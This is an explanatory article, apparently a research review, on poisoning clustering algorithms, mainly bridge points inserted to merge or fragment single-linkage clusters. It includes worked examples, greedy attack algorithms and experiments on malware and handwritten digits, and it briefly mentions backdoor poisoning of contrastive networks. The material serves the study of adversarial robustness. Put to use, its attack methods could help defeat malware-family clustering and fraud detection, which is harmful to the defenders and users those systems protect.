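# Poisoning clustering algorithms with bridge points and other inserted data

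## What does clustering do, and how can an attacker's points reach it?

Clustering sorts unlabelled data into groups. A clustering algorithm takes a set of points, each a list of numbers that describes one object (an image, a program, a customer), and puts points that lie close together into the same group, or cluster. Marketing departments use clustering to divide customers into segments, and security analysts use it to sort new malware into families.

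Poisoning a clustering algorithm means adding or altering data so that the algorithm gives a wrong result when run on the whole dataset. The result is judged against the clean clustering, which is the grouping the algorithm gives without the attacker's changes. The attack can cause merging, where several clean clusters end up in one, or fragmentation, where one clean cluster ends up in several. How many points an attacker needs for either depends a good deal on the algorithm's rule for grouping points.

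### How the algorithms group points

In k-means, the user fixes the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make the total squared distance from each point x to its nearest centre c as small as possible:

φ = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖²

Finding the best centres exactly is NP-hard (nobody knows a method that does it in polynomial time), so in practice people use a local search due to Lloyd. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, set out its steps:

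1. Pick k starting centres, usually at random from the data points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters no longer change.

Steps 2 and 3 never increase φ, and there are at most kⁿ ways to divide n points among k clusters, so the search always stops, though it can stop at a poor clustering. Arthur and Vassilvitskii note that on some datasets the final φ is arbitrarily many times larger than the best possible one, even with random starting centres. The third step matters most to an attacker because every point in a cluster affects the mean, including points the attacker inserted.

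Agglomerative hierarchical clustering works from the bottom up. In the scheme that Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023) give in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, each of the n points starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm then merges the two closest clusters, again and again, until after n − 1 merges only one is left. The distance between two single points is plain enough, but the distance between two clusters needs a definition, and that definition is the linkage. Single linkage takes the distance between the closest pair of points, one from each cluster. Complete linkage takes the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward linkage works differently: it merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance of points from their cluster's mean. Hamlomo and Atemkeng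 (2026), in *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms for Local and Non-Local Similarity*, write the cost of merging clusters A and B, with means μ_A and μ_B, as

ΔE = (|A| · |B|) / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

This is exactly the amount by which the merge raises the k-means quantity φ when each centre sits at its cluster's mean.

Four points on a line, with a at 0, b at 1, c at 4 and d at 5, show how the linkages differ. Every linkage first joins a with b and c with d. The distance between {a,b} and {c,d} is then 3 under single linkage (from b to c), 5 under complete linkage (from a to d) and 4 under average linkage. Ward's cost of merging them is (2 · 2 / 4) · 4² = 16.

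A tree called a dendrogram records the merges, and the height of each join is the linkage distance at which it happened. Under single linkage, the four points give joins at heights 1, 1 and 3. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) stresses that getting clusters from the tree requires an outside rule for cutting it, either at a given height or into a given number of clusters. A cut at height 2 gives {a,b} and {c,d}. If an attacker inserts a point at 2.5, it lies 1.5 from both b and c, so single linkage with the same cut puts all the points in one cluster. A point placed in a gap to join the clusters on either side is called a bridge point.

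Density-based methods look for crowded regions. The best known is DBSCAN, which Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sonic*. A point is a core point if at least minPts points lie within a distance ε of it, and core points within ε of each other share a cluster. If a point is not a core point and has no core point within ε, the algorithm leaves it out of every cluster and marks it as noise.

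Spectral clustering turns the data into a graph whose edges have more weight between more similar points. It then computes the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W, where W holds the edge weights and D holds the total edge weight at each point. The eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues of L give each point k new coordinates, and k-means groups the points using those coordinates. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) is a standard introduction to the method.

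### Where outsiders supply the data

In security work, the people who run a clustering algorithm mostly don't produce the data themselves, which gives attackers a way to insert points. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, give the example of honeypots, machines that analysts deliberately leave open to infection to collect malware. A malware writer can send samples to a honeypot without access to the rest of the collection. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, observe that anyone can submit files to VirusTotal or Anubis, and that registered users collect malware from these public analysis services. If an analyst clusters a collection from either kind of source, part of the input may come straight from an adversary.

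Analysts use the resulting clusters to make decisions. For example, some systems cluster malware by its web traffic and use each cluster to derive a signature, a pattern that lets a network filter recognise the whole family. Mixed-up clusters produce poor signatures, which Biggio and colleagues say are likely to lower detection rates, cause more false alarms and make it harder to find the right removal tool after an infection.

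App stores are in a similar position, since the developers under suspicion upload the apps. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, mention AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones because comparing every pair takes too long. Outside malware, Villani and colleagues list finding the main topics in large collections of text, spotting accounts that impersonate brands on social media, and identifying fraudulent transactions. In the last two, the people the system is meant to catch create some of the data.

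The share of the data an attacker could control varies a lot between these cases. A honeypot operator may receive many samples from one source without knowing it. Someone defrauding a bank has to pay for each transaction, or at least carry it out. To account for this variation, papers treat the attacker's share as a parameter and raise it step by step.

### The attacker model

In 2008, Dutrisac and Skillicorn described how to hide points at the fringe of an existing cluster and how to merge two clusters by placing points between them. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues introduced a formal framework for specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then deriving the best attack by solving an optimisation problem.

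An attacker's goal includes both the kind of harm and which samples it affects. An availability attack makes the whole clustering useless. An integrity attack changes the clustering of certain samples and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, so that the system seems to work normally. A privacy attack extracts information about the system's users from the clustered data. An attack can be targeted, affecting only a chosen set of samples, or indiscriminate, in which case it may affect any of them.

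An attacker may know the dataset, the features (how the system turns an object into numbers), the algorithm, and the algorithm's settings. For hierarchical clustering, knowing the algorithm includes knowing how the defender cuts the dendrogram. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge. An attacker without the dataset may still collect a substitute from the same source, for example by running a honeypot.

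An attacker can interfere with a classifier either when it learns from one set of data or when it later judges new data. Clustering usually has no second stage, so the attacker can interfere only through the data being grouped. Biggio and colleagues limit the number of points the attacker may add. Where a sample has to keep working as malware or spam, they also limit how far the attacker may change it.

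In general form, the attacker picks a set of attack points A′ from the permitted sets Ω(A), where A is whatever samples the attacker starts with, so as to

maximise E_θ∼μ [ g(A′; θ) ]

Here g measures how well A′ serves the attacker's goal, θ represents complete knowledge of the system, and the probability distribution μ represents the attacker's uncertainty about θ. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows θ exactly, so the objective no longer needs an expectation.

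Poisoning, in this framework, is the indiscriminate attack on availability. Let D be the clean data, f the clustering algorithm and C = f(D) the clean clustering. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise d_c(C, f_D(D ∪ A′)), with at most m points in A′

The notation f_D means running the algorithm on all the data, attack points included, and then keeping only the cluster assignments of the points in D. The damage is the distance d_c between the two groupings. The score leaves out the attack points because otherwise an attacker could raise it simply by adding points in odd places, without changing how the points in D are grouped. Biggio and colleagues also require every feature of an attack point to stay within fixed bounds, such as the smallest box that holds all the data, which rules out placing a single point enormously far away.

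Obfuscation is the targeted attack on integrity. The attacker already has samples to hide and wants them in a particular existing cluster, with everyone else's points where they were. Writing Cᵗ for the grouping the attacker would like to see, the problem is to

minimise d_c(Cᵗ, f(D ∪ A′)), with no sample moved farther than d_max

Biggio and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by trying to slip 100 images of a 3 into a cluster of 6s, in a dataset that also had separate clusters of 0s and 1s. They got almost exactly the grouping they wanted when each image could move a distance of about 3 to 4 in a space of 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. At the lower end of that range, the altered 3s still looked much like 3s. The attack worked less well when the images could move farther, because the 3s nearest the 6s moved in among them and no longer linked the remaining 3s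 to the cluster.

A poisoning attacker tries to make d_c large, even if the damage is noticeable, while an obfuscating attacker tries to keep the rest of the output looking unchanged. Most experiments on attacking clustering, and nearly everything below, concern poisoning.

There is no formula for how a hierarchical clustering changes when one point moves, so in principle the attacker has to try a placement, rerun the algorithm and check the result. Biggio and colleagues shorten the search with heuristics that try only points in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. The search produces only a list of feature values, and for malware, someone still has to build a program that has them.

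### How much does the attacker know?

Perfect knowledge is more than a real attacker is likely to have, but assuming it gives a worst case. If an attacker who can rerun the defender's exact computation does little harm, weaker attackers should do no better. Great harm from such an attacker doesn't by itself show how much a real one could do.

Parts of the assumption are plausible. Malheur, the malware-clustering tool that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2014, is open source, so its features are public. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017) assumes that every attacker knows the features, algorithms and settings, because developers often publish them, and varies only what the attacker knows about the data. An attacker with minimal knowledge sees only the traffic of the machines they have infected. One with moderate knowledge resembles a sophisticated group that has bought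 or stolen large datasets. One with perfect knowledge has the defender's whole dataset and can reconstruct the clusters.

Cinà and colleagues instead assume an attacker who has the feature values of the whole dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the defender runs. This attacker can only submit data and see which clusters come back.

### Inserting points and altering them

In the 2013 model, the attacker adds points and leaves the clean ones unchanged. Cinà and colleagues instead keep the number of points fixed and let the attacker slightly perturb the feature values of samples from a chosen set already in the dataset, changing each value by at most δ. To keep the attack hard to spot, they also penalize it by the number of altered values times the largest alteration. Villani and colleagues likewise let the attacker perturb only a small part of the dataset.

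Whether an attacker would realistically insert points or alter existing ones depends on the setting. Submitting new malware to a public service inserts points, while slightly adjusting one's own transactions or posts alters points that would be in the data anyway. Unlike inserting, altering moves a point from its old place, so it can thin out a cluster while filling a gap.

The difference also affects how to read the results. With inserted points, the damage score covers only the clean points. With altered points, both groups of researchers compare the clusterings over the whole dataset, including the attacker's samples. If an attacker moves a tenth of the points into another cluster, the score worsens even if every other point stays in its original cluster. Part of the reported damage is therefore the attacker's own change to the altered points.

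Related attacks now exist for neural networks that learn from unlabelled data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) cites CorruptEncoder, which poisons a small portion of such data to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that carries over to tasks later built on the network. But most of this research measures the harm in a later classification or detection task, and provides little evidence about the effect on clusters.

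### Measuring the damage

To compute d_c, write a clustering of n points into k clusters as a table Y with n rows and k columns, with a 1 where a point belongs to a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product YYᵀ is then an n-by-n table that has a 1 for every pair of points in the same cluster and a 0 for every pair in different ones. If Y′ is the table after the attack, the clustering distance is

d_c = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F

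where the subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add them up, take the square root.

Suppose the same four points have clean clusters {a,b} and {c,d}, and an attack merges them into {a,b,c,d}. The pairs a–b and c–d are still together. The pairs a–c, a–d, b–c and b–d were apart and are now together. Each of these 4 changed pairs appears twice in the table, for example as (a,c) and (c,a), so 8 entries differ by 1 and d_c = √8, or about 2.83.

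Both papers by Biggio and colleagues describe d_c as the number of pairs on which two clusterings disagree, but the formula gives the square root of the number of ordered pairs, which counts each pair twice. When reading their graphs, this matters because doubling d_c takes four times as many changed pairs. In the 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues report a value of 250 on a set of 329 malware samples and interpret it as 250 changed pairs. The formula gives 250² = 62,500 ordered pairs, or 31,250 unordered pairs. That is 58% of the 53,956 pairs in the dataset, far worse than their wording suggests. The mistake is easy to make because the largest possible d_c is √(n(n − 1)), just under n, so "250 out of 329" looks like a share of the samples.

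Large clusters dominate this measure. Merging a cluster of p points with one of q points changes p·q pairs, so merging two clusters of 100 points gives d_c = √20,000, about 141, whereas separating one point from a cluster of 100 gives about 14. Splitting a cluster of 200 into two halves also gives 141, so a reader cannot tell from d_c alone whether clusters merged or split.

To show whether an attack has split clusters or merged them, Biggio and colleagues use two further measures. Split is the largest number of final clusters that contain points from any one clean cluster. Merge is the largest number of clean clusters that have points in any one final cluster. Both equal 1 when nothing has changed. They are crude measures, because one stray point counts as much as half a cluster and only the worst-hit cluster affects the result.

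Where the true families are known, one can compare the result with the truth instead of with the clean clustering. Biggio and colleagues use the F-measure for this. Let c_ij be the number of samples of family i in cluster j. Then

precision π = (1/n) Σ_j max_i c_ij, recall ρ = (1/n) Σ_i max_j c_ij, F = 2πρ / (π + ρ)

Precision falls when clusters mix families, and recall falls when families are split across clusters. If all points end up in one cluster, recall is 1, and with k families of equal size, F is 2/(k + 1). F is therefore still 0.67 when two such families merge completely, and 0.33 when five do.

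Later papers mostly report adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Mutual information, MI, is the amount by which knowing a point's cluster in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other. Used raw, it rewards small clusters. *FastAMI* (2023) gives the extreme case: if both groupings put every one of N points in a cluster of its own, MI reaches its maximum, log N. The adjustment subtracts the value one would expect by chance, E[MI], which comes from shuffling the points at random while the number and sizes of the clusters stay fixed. In the version that Villani and colleagues use,

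AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (max{H, H′} − E[MI])

where H and H′ are the entropies of the two groupings, that is, the uncertainty about a random point's cluster in each. Identical groupings score 1. Groupings made independently at random score 0 on average, which is the property that statisticians want from such an adjustment, according to *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022). Some authors put the mean or the minimum of the two entropies in place of the maximum, so AMI values from different papers are not always strictly comparable.

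In the four-point example, these measures give different results for the same event. The table assumes that {a,b} and {c,d} are both the clean clusters and the true families.

| Grouping after the attack | d_c | Split | Merge | F-measure | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {c,d} (no change) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a,b,c,d} (merging) | 2.83 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} (fragmentation) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

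The last row also shows why the adjustment is necessary. Anyone who knows which of the four single-point clusters a point is in also knows its clean cluster, so the raw mutual information is as high as for a perfect match. Any shuffling of the points would give the same value, so AMI is 0.

Two conventions affect the published figures. In hierarchical clustering, the attack changes the dendrogram, which must then be cut again to produce clusters. Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm choose the cut that gives the lowest d_c, so their figures show the least damage that a given set of attack points does under any cut they allow. A real defender couldn't choose the cut this way, because it requires knowing the clean clustering. Density-based methods can label points as noise. If an attack turns a whole cluster into noise and noise is treated as a single cluster, the points still appear to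 be together and the score barely drops. Villani and colleagues therefore give every noise point its own label before they compute AMI.

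## How do a few points between clusters merge them or break them up?

About a decade before anyone published an attack on clustering, Guha, Rastogi and Shim (1998) described in *CURE* the weakness that the attacks would use. In their example, a narrow string of points runs between two long, thin clusters, and single linkage joins the two into one. They call this the chaining effect and count it as a drawback of the method. Merging clusters by the distance between their means did no better on the same data, because it split the long clusters and joined pieces of neighbouring ones.

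Chaining happens because single linkage depends only on where two clusters come closest, so a chain of points can grow over a long distance regardless of the clusters' overall shape. In an example with 30 news documents from the Stanford NLP Group's *Single-link and complete-link clustering*, the last eleven single-linkage merges each add one document or a pair, and no cut of the dendrogram gives two groups of similar size. Complete linkage splits the same documents into groups of 16 and 14.

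Nobody planted the chain in those documents, but Dutrisac's master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World* (2007), studied how to make such analyses fail on purpose, as a way to resist automated surveillance. It developed attacks on cluster analysis, classification and association rules. Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, then considered the records of people in hiding. What these people do makes their records unusual, but not very unusual, because they try to look normal. The records therefore tend to form small clusters at the fringes of normal ones, where many mainstream algorithms cannot detect them. Dutrisac and Skillicorn also report that adding a few carefully chosen records easily subverts more sophisticated algorithms.

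Later advice was fairly general. In *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, Skillicorn (2009) argues that data analysis must keep adapting as adversaries and normal behaviour change. Skillicorn's later list of practical advice, *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, notes that hierarchical clustering can expose a small group of adversaries because the group's branch joins the dendrogram late. A bridge can remove that clue by lowering the height at which the branch joins.

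### How many points does a bridge need?

Suppose the defender uses single linkage and cuts the dendrogram at height t. Two points are then in the same cluster exactly when a path of data points connects them with no step longer than t. An attacker who wants to merge two clusters has to insert points that complete such a path between them.

Let g be the distance between the closest points of the two clusters, with g larger than t. If the attacker spaces m points evenly along the straight line between those closest points, they divide the gap into m + 1 hops, each of length g/(m + 1). The bridge works if

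g/(m + 1) ≤ t

so the attacker needs the smallest m that satisfies this, which is g/t rounded up, minus one. No other arrangement across the gap needs fewer points. The m + 1 hops must cover a total distance of at least g, so the longest of them is at least g/(m + 1). The only possible saving comes from a third cluster that lies between the two and serves as a free stepping stone.

The formula contains neither the number of clean points nor the number of features. If g and t stay the same, merging two clusters of 100,000 points takes no more attack points than merging two clusters of ten, so the attacker's share of a large dataset can be tiny.

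For example, suppose two clean clusters on a line, A = {0, 1, 2.2} and B = {6.2, 7.2, 8.2}, are separated by a gap of 4, and the cut is at height 1.5. One point in the middle would leave hops of 2, which are too long, but two evenly spaced points leave hops of 1.33 and merge the clusters. Three points, at 3.2, 4.2 and 5.2, leave hops of 1 and also merge them, but the third point is unnecessary at this cut.

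Now suppose the defender asks for two clusters instead of fixing a height. To divide a single-linkage tree into k clusters, the algorithm removes the k − 1 longest links, so here it removes one. With two attack points, the longest links are the 1.33 hops in the bridge. The algorithm cuts one of them, and A and B stay intact in separate clusters. With three attack points, every hop has length 1, and the longest link is the 1.2 link between 1 and 2.2, inside A. The algorithm cuts there, so one cluster is {0, 1} and the other is everything else.

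| Attack points | Clean points after a cut at height 1.5 | Clean points after a cut into two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| none | {0, 1, 2.2}, {6.2, 7.2, 8.2} | {0, 1, 2.2}, {6.2, 7.2, 8.2} |
| 3.53, 4.87 | all six together | {0, 1, 2.2}, {6.2, 7.2, 8.2} |
| 3.2, 4.2, 5.2 | all six together | {0, 1}, {2.2, 6.2, 7.2, 8.2} |

If the defender cuts at a fixed height, the three-point bridge merges A and B without splitting either. If the defender fixes the number of clusters instead, the bridge splits A and attaches a piece of it to B. In this second case, the bridge's hops must be shorter than the longest link inside a clean cluster, whatever the original cut height was.

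If the cut height is fixed, inserted points can never separate two clean points. This follows from an observation in *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (2024) about the path between any two points that has the shortest possible longest hop. Deleting other points can remove paths but not create any, so that longest hop can only grow or stay the same. Adding points keeps every old path and may create better ones, so the longest hop can only shrink or stay the same. Inserted points can therefore break up a cluster only if the cut moves lower. The defender may lower it deliberately, or it may drop because the number of clusters is fixed, as in the example.

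### One point can be enough

If the defender fixes the number of clusters, k, an attacker can also merge clusters without a bridge. Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Clustering Oligarchies* (2013) that k − 1 added points can force all the clean data into one cluster, however well separated the clean clusters are. The attacker puts the points far from the data and far from each other. Single, complete and average linkage then give each added point its own cluster, which leaves only one for everything else. In the example above with k = 2, a single point at 13 is enough to merge A and B, because it lies 4.8 from the nearest clean point and the gap between A and B is only 4. The attacker needs empty space to place the points far enough away, so the proof assumes that the clean data span less than half the width of the region where the attacker may place points, and that each clean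 cluster spans less than a quarter of it.

Adding or removing one ordinary point can also change single linkage's clusters a great deal. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) proves this with n points on a line, separated by nearly equal gaps that grow slightly from left to right. The defender wants two clusters, and because the last gap is the widest, the algorithm separates only the rightmost point from the rest. Deleting the i-th point roughly doubles the gap there and moves the split to it, which changes the cluster of n − i points. Averaged over all possible deletions, (n − 1)/2 points change cluster, which is nearly half the dataset.

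The same example works in reverse as an insertion. Putting the deleted point back closes the widest gap and moves the split to the far end of the line. The data are contrived so that the split could fall at nearly any gap. The same work shows that single linkage can be much less sensitive when the dataset has strong cluster structure, but that result is for deleting a random point, and an attacker chooses points deliberately.

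### Searching for the best place

On a line or in a plot, the gaps are easy to see. With hundreds of features an attacker has to search for them. When Biggio and colleagues mapped the damage d_c against the position of one attack point in a two-dimensional dataset, the highest values lay between clusters that were fairly close to each other. They built a greedy attack on this, which adds one point at a time and never revises an earlier choice:

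1. Run single linkage on the current data, including any attack points already added, and cut the dendrogram into k clusters.
2. Find the k − 1 links that the cut removed. Each joins two points in different clusters, and the place midway between them is a candidate.
3. Score the k − 1 candidates and add the one with the highest score.
4. Go back to step 1 until the attacker has no points left.

The dendrogram already contains the links, so finding the candidates takes almost no computation. The number of candidates depends on k, not on the number of features. A midpoint always stays within the limits on the attacker's feature values, because each of its values is the average of two values that occur in the data.

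There are three versions of the attack, and they differ only in how they score the candidates.

Bridge (Best) adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering and measures the actual d_c. With k clusters, this takes k − 1 runs for every attack point, which is three runs for four clusters and 99 for 100 clusters.

Bridge (Hard) avoids these reruns by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters on either side. It changes the table of cluster assignments to match and computes d_c from the changed table. Merging clusters of p and q points changes p·q pairs, so the method favours bridges between large clusters. The assumption can be wrong, because one point in the middle of a wide gap may not join anything.

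Bridge (Soft) addresses a weakness of the one-at-a-time search, which the example with A and B illustrates. The midpoint rule would first propose 4.2 and then the middle of each half, 3.2 and 5.2. At a cut height of 1.5, the first two points leave the clean clusters unchanged, and only the third merges them. An attacker who scores candidates by the actual d_c therefore sees no gain from starting this bridge. If a single point closes another gap, Bridge (Best) places its point there, even if the clusters on either side are small.

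To give partial credit, Bridge (Soft) replaces the zeros and ones in the table of assignments with probabilities. Like Bridge (Hard), it assumes that the candidate will merge its neighbours. It then estimates how likely each point x_i is to belong to cluster c_k as

y′_ik = p(x_i | c_k) · p(c_k) / p(x_i)

where p(c_k) is the cluster's share of the points, p(x_i) makes the probabilities for each point add up to 1, and

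p(x_i | c_k) = (1/|c_k|) Σ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / h), summed over the points x_j in c_k

This is a kernel density estimate, in which every point in the cluster contributes an amount that decreases with its distance from x_i. Multiplying the two terms cancels out the size of the cluster, so y′_ik is the share of all the contributions at x_i that comes from points in c_k. The scores now vary smoothly, and a place between two large clusters can score well even if joining them would take several points.

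The bandwidth h controls how quickly the contributions shrink with distance. When h is very small, only the nearest points count and the probabilities return to zeros and ones. When h is very large, all points count equally and every point gets the same probabilities. Biggio and colleagues describe these two extremes the other way round, which doesn't fit their formula. They set h to about the average distance between two samples, which was roughly 2, 0.2 and 1 on their three datasets.

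Neither Bridge (Hard) nor Bridge (Soft) reruns the clustering to choose a point. The attacker still needs one run after each insertion to find the new links, but that takes far less computation than k − 1 runs.

### Experiments on shapes, malware and digits

Biggio and colleagues compared the three attacks with two that ignore the gaps between clusters. Random adds a point anywhere in the smallest box that holds the data. Random (Best) draws k − 1 such points, tries each one and keeps the most damaging, so it runs the clustering algorithm as many times as Bridge (Best). In every experiment the attacker had perfect knowledge, and each result is an average over five random samples of the data.

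The artificial data had two features and formed banana-shaped groups, which single linkage divided into four clean clusters. Each run began with 80 points and added up to 20 attack points, so the attacker controlled 20% of the data by the end.

The malware samples were collected in March 2010. Six features described each sample's web traffic: the number of GET requests, the number of POST requests, the average URL length, the average number of parameters in a request, the average amount of data sent by POST, and the average response length. Each run used 475 samples and up to 25 attack points, or 5%. The experiment simplified an existing system for producing network signatures by keeping only the first of its two clustering stages and replacing the original algorithm, BIRCH, with single linkage. The results therefore show how exposed the features are under single linkage, but they don't demonstrate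 an attack on the system itself.

For their image experiment, Biggio and colleagues used handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s from MNIST, a standard collection. Each of an image's 784 pixels is a feature. To get three clean clusters, they kept only the 700 images of each digit that were closest to that digit's average, then drew 330 of each digit for every run. The attacker could add 10 images to these 990, or 1%.

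After each insertion, the algorithm could choose a new number of clusters, from 2 to 50 for the first two datasets and from 2 to 100 for the digits. The table gives the Split and Merge values at the end of the attack.

| Attack | Banana (20%): Split | Merge | Malware (5%): Split | Merge | Digits (1%): Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
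| Random (Best) | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 | 1.22 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 34.0 | 1.02 |

These Split and Merge figures must be averages over all the clusters, although the formulas define both measures for the worst-hit cluster. The worst-hit cluster would give a whole number in each run, and five whole numbers can't average to 1.02. The figures are also consistent with each other if they are averages. Split times the number of clean clusters should then equal Merge times the number of final clusters, because both products count the pairs of clean and final clusters that share at least one point.

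On the banana data, this gives about 7 final clusters for Bridge (Best) and between 12 and 13 for the other two bridge attacks, which agrees with the reported range of 7 to 14. All three did similar damage as measured by d_c, and all clearly beat the random attacks. The gap between Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) is far too small to matter, because the standard deviation of their Split values between runs is about 1.4. Even Random did noticeable harm here, since a point placed at random in a small two-dimensional box has a fair chance of landing near existing data.

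On the malware data, Biggio and colleagues give the number of clean clusters as about nine in one place and three in another. Only nine fits their other figures. With nine, Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) end with about 22 and 20 clusters, close to the reported 20 to 25, but with three they would both end with about seven. Bridge (Soft) gradually outperformed the others as the share of attack points approached 5%. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to gaps too wide for a single point to bridge, which Bridge (Best) skips and Bridge (Hard) selects only sometimes. Bridge (Best) caused more merging and less fragmentation than the other two, and less damage overall.

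The attacks had their largest effect on the digits, where two attack images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to drive the number of clusters to the permitted maximum of 100. The first images that the bridge attacks added looked like the two digits they were meant to connect, either a 0 and a 6 or a 1 and a 6. By the tenth image, the attacks were placing points inside the remains of the 0 cluster, which had no further effect because the number of clusters was already at its limit. Bridge (Soft) had no advantage here, probably because h was about 1. At that setting, an image at distance 4 contributes exp(−16), roughly a ten-millionth of what an identical image would, so the soft assignments were probably almost the same as the hard ones.

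Biggio and colleagues describe the final digit clusters as almost pure and conclude that the attack fragmented the digits without merging them, but the averages could also describe a result in which most of the images are in one mixed cluster. A Merge value of 1.02 over 100 clusters means 102 cases in which a digit appears in a cluster. That could be 99 clusters with one digit each and one cluster with all three, or 98 clusters with one digit each and two clusters with two. Neither Split nor Merge measures how many images a cluster contains. If the 99 pure clusters were single images, the remaining cluster would hold 891 of the 990 images, with the three digits thoroughly mixed. Single linkage often gives this kind of result, as the chain of news documents illustrates.

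### Why random points fail when there are many features

The random attack had no effect on how the clean malware and digit samples were clustered. Each random point became a new cluster, and the clean points stayed in their original clusters. To act as a bridge, a point has to lie within the cut height of both clusters, and the share of the space where this is possible shrinks rapidly as the number of features grows. A circle of radius 0.1 covers about 3% of a unit square, but a ball of the same radius fills only about five millionths of a unit cube in six dimensions, the number of features in the malware data. Even 475 such balls, one around every malware sample, would fill at most 0.25% of the space. For images with 784 pixels, the chance of a random point landing close enough to both clusters is practically zero, and the random attack images looked like noise.

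With a few extra attempts, Random (Best) can do much better than Random. On the malware data it reached a Merge value of 1.34, slightly above that of any bridge attack, though it did not fragment any clusters. On the digits it was as ineffective as Random.

Biggio and colleagues conclude that extra features protect against random points but make clustering much more vulnerable to well-designed ones. The protection against random points follows from the geometry, but the claim about well-designed points rests on a comparison of three datasets that also differ in many other ways, including size, number of clean clusters and how the samples were selected. A plausible mechanism is that a point placed midway between two clusters splits the gap into two hops, each half as long. In data with many features, the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the same cluster can be almost as large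 as the distance to another cluster. Half the gap is then shorter than many of the links that hold the clean clusters together, so any cut low enough to break the bridge also breaks the clusters. In two dimensions with dense clusters, the links inside a cluster are much shorter than the gap, so an attacker needs more points to get the same effect.

### How the choice of cut produces fragmentation

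In these experiments, the algorithm always chose the cut that gave the lowest d_c, which favours the defender. For the malware data, Biggio and colleagues had picked the clean clusters with the Davies–Bouldin index, a score that is low when clusters are compact and far apart. A real defender could use this index again to choose a cut after the attack, but the experiments didn't measure how much worse that cut would be.

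Choosing the cut with the lowest d_c also affects the kind of damage that appears. At the original cut height, the bridges could only have merged clusters, because added points never separate clean ones at a fixed height. Every fragment in the table therefore exists because the algorithm moved the cut, which can lower d_c. If a bridge merges two clusters of p points each, p² pairs change. Breaking both clusters into single points changes only p(p − 1) pairs, so it gives a slightly lower d_c than leaving them merged.

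The incentive to split clusters was even stronger for the digits. Merging all three clusters changes 3 · 330² = 326,700 pairs, while breaking them all into single images changes 162,855, about half as many. Suppose that two bridges have joined all the digits into one cluster and that a lower cut detaches a single image. This wrongly separates the image from 329 images of the same digit but correctly separates it from 660 images of other digits. The score improves, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cut until it reaches the limit of 100 clusters. The final number of clusters may therefore depend as much on the cut rule and its limit as on the attack. An analyst who had kept the original cut height would probably have seen one large cluster containing all three digits.

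Fixing the number of clusters would also have changed the result for random points. They did no harm to the digits because the algorithm could add a cluster for each one. Two points drawn at random from a box with 784 features, each between 0 and 1, lie about √(784/6), or 11, apart on average. The actual box is narrower for pixels that are nearly always black, but the noise images were probably still farther from everything than the digits were from each other. If so, and if the defender had required three clusters, two noise images would have formed two of them and left all the 0s, 1s and 6s in the third. Ackerman and colleagues describe this attack, which an attacker could carry out without knowing where any gap is.

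When Biggio and colleagues returned to malware in 2014, they cut the dendrogram at a chosen distance, so they mainly describe how the attack merges clusters.

### Bridges that formed by accident

The obfuscation test described earlier, in which 3s moved towards a cluster of 6s, produced bridges that nobody had designed. For each 3, called a, Biggio and colleagues found the nearest 6, called d, and moved the 3 towards it in a straight line:

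a′ = a + α(d − a), with α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖)

A 3 therefore moved by d_max, or stopped earlier if it reached the 6. The defender again had a helpful cut rule. It chose the grouping closest to the algorithm's output with unaltered 3s, in which all four digits were in separate clusters.

For small values of d_max the 3s remained separate. As d_max rose, their cluster broke into two or three pieces before it joined the 6s. The cut rule was again the cause, because a lower cut fragmented the 3s but kept some of them out of the 6 cluster for longer. The number of clusters fell to three, as the attacker wanted, only at a d_max of about 3 to 4, when some of the altered 3s lay in the gap and acted as bridges. Above that range, the number returned to four.

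This setback must end at some point as the limit is raised, because with no limit every 3 would become an exact copy of a 6. It happens because a simple rule moves every image as far as allowed, even if the image would be more useful in the gap. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could hide the 3s by altering only a very small number of them to form a bridge and leaving the rest untouched. They didn't test this.

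## Do other merging rules and density requirements stop bridge points?

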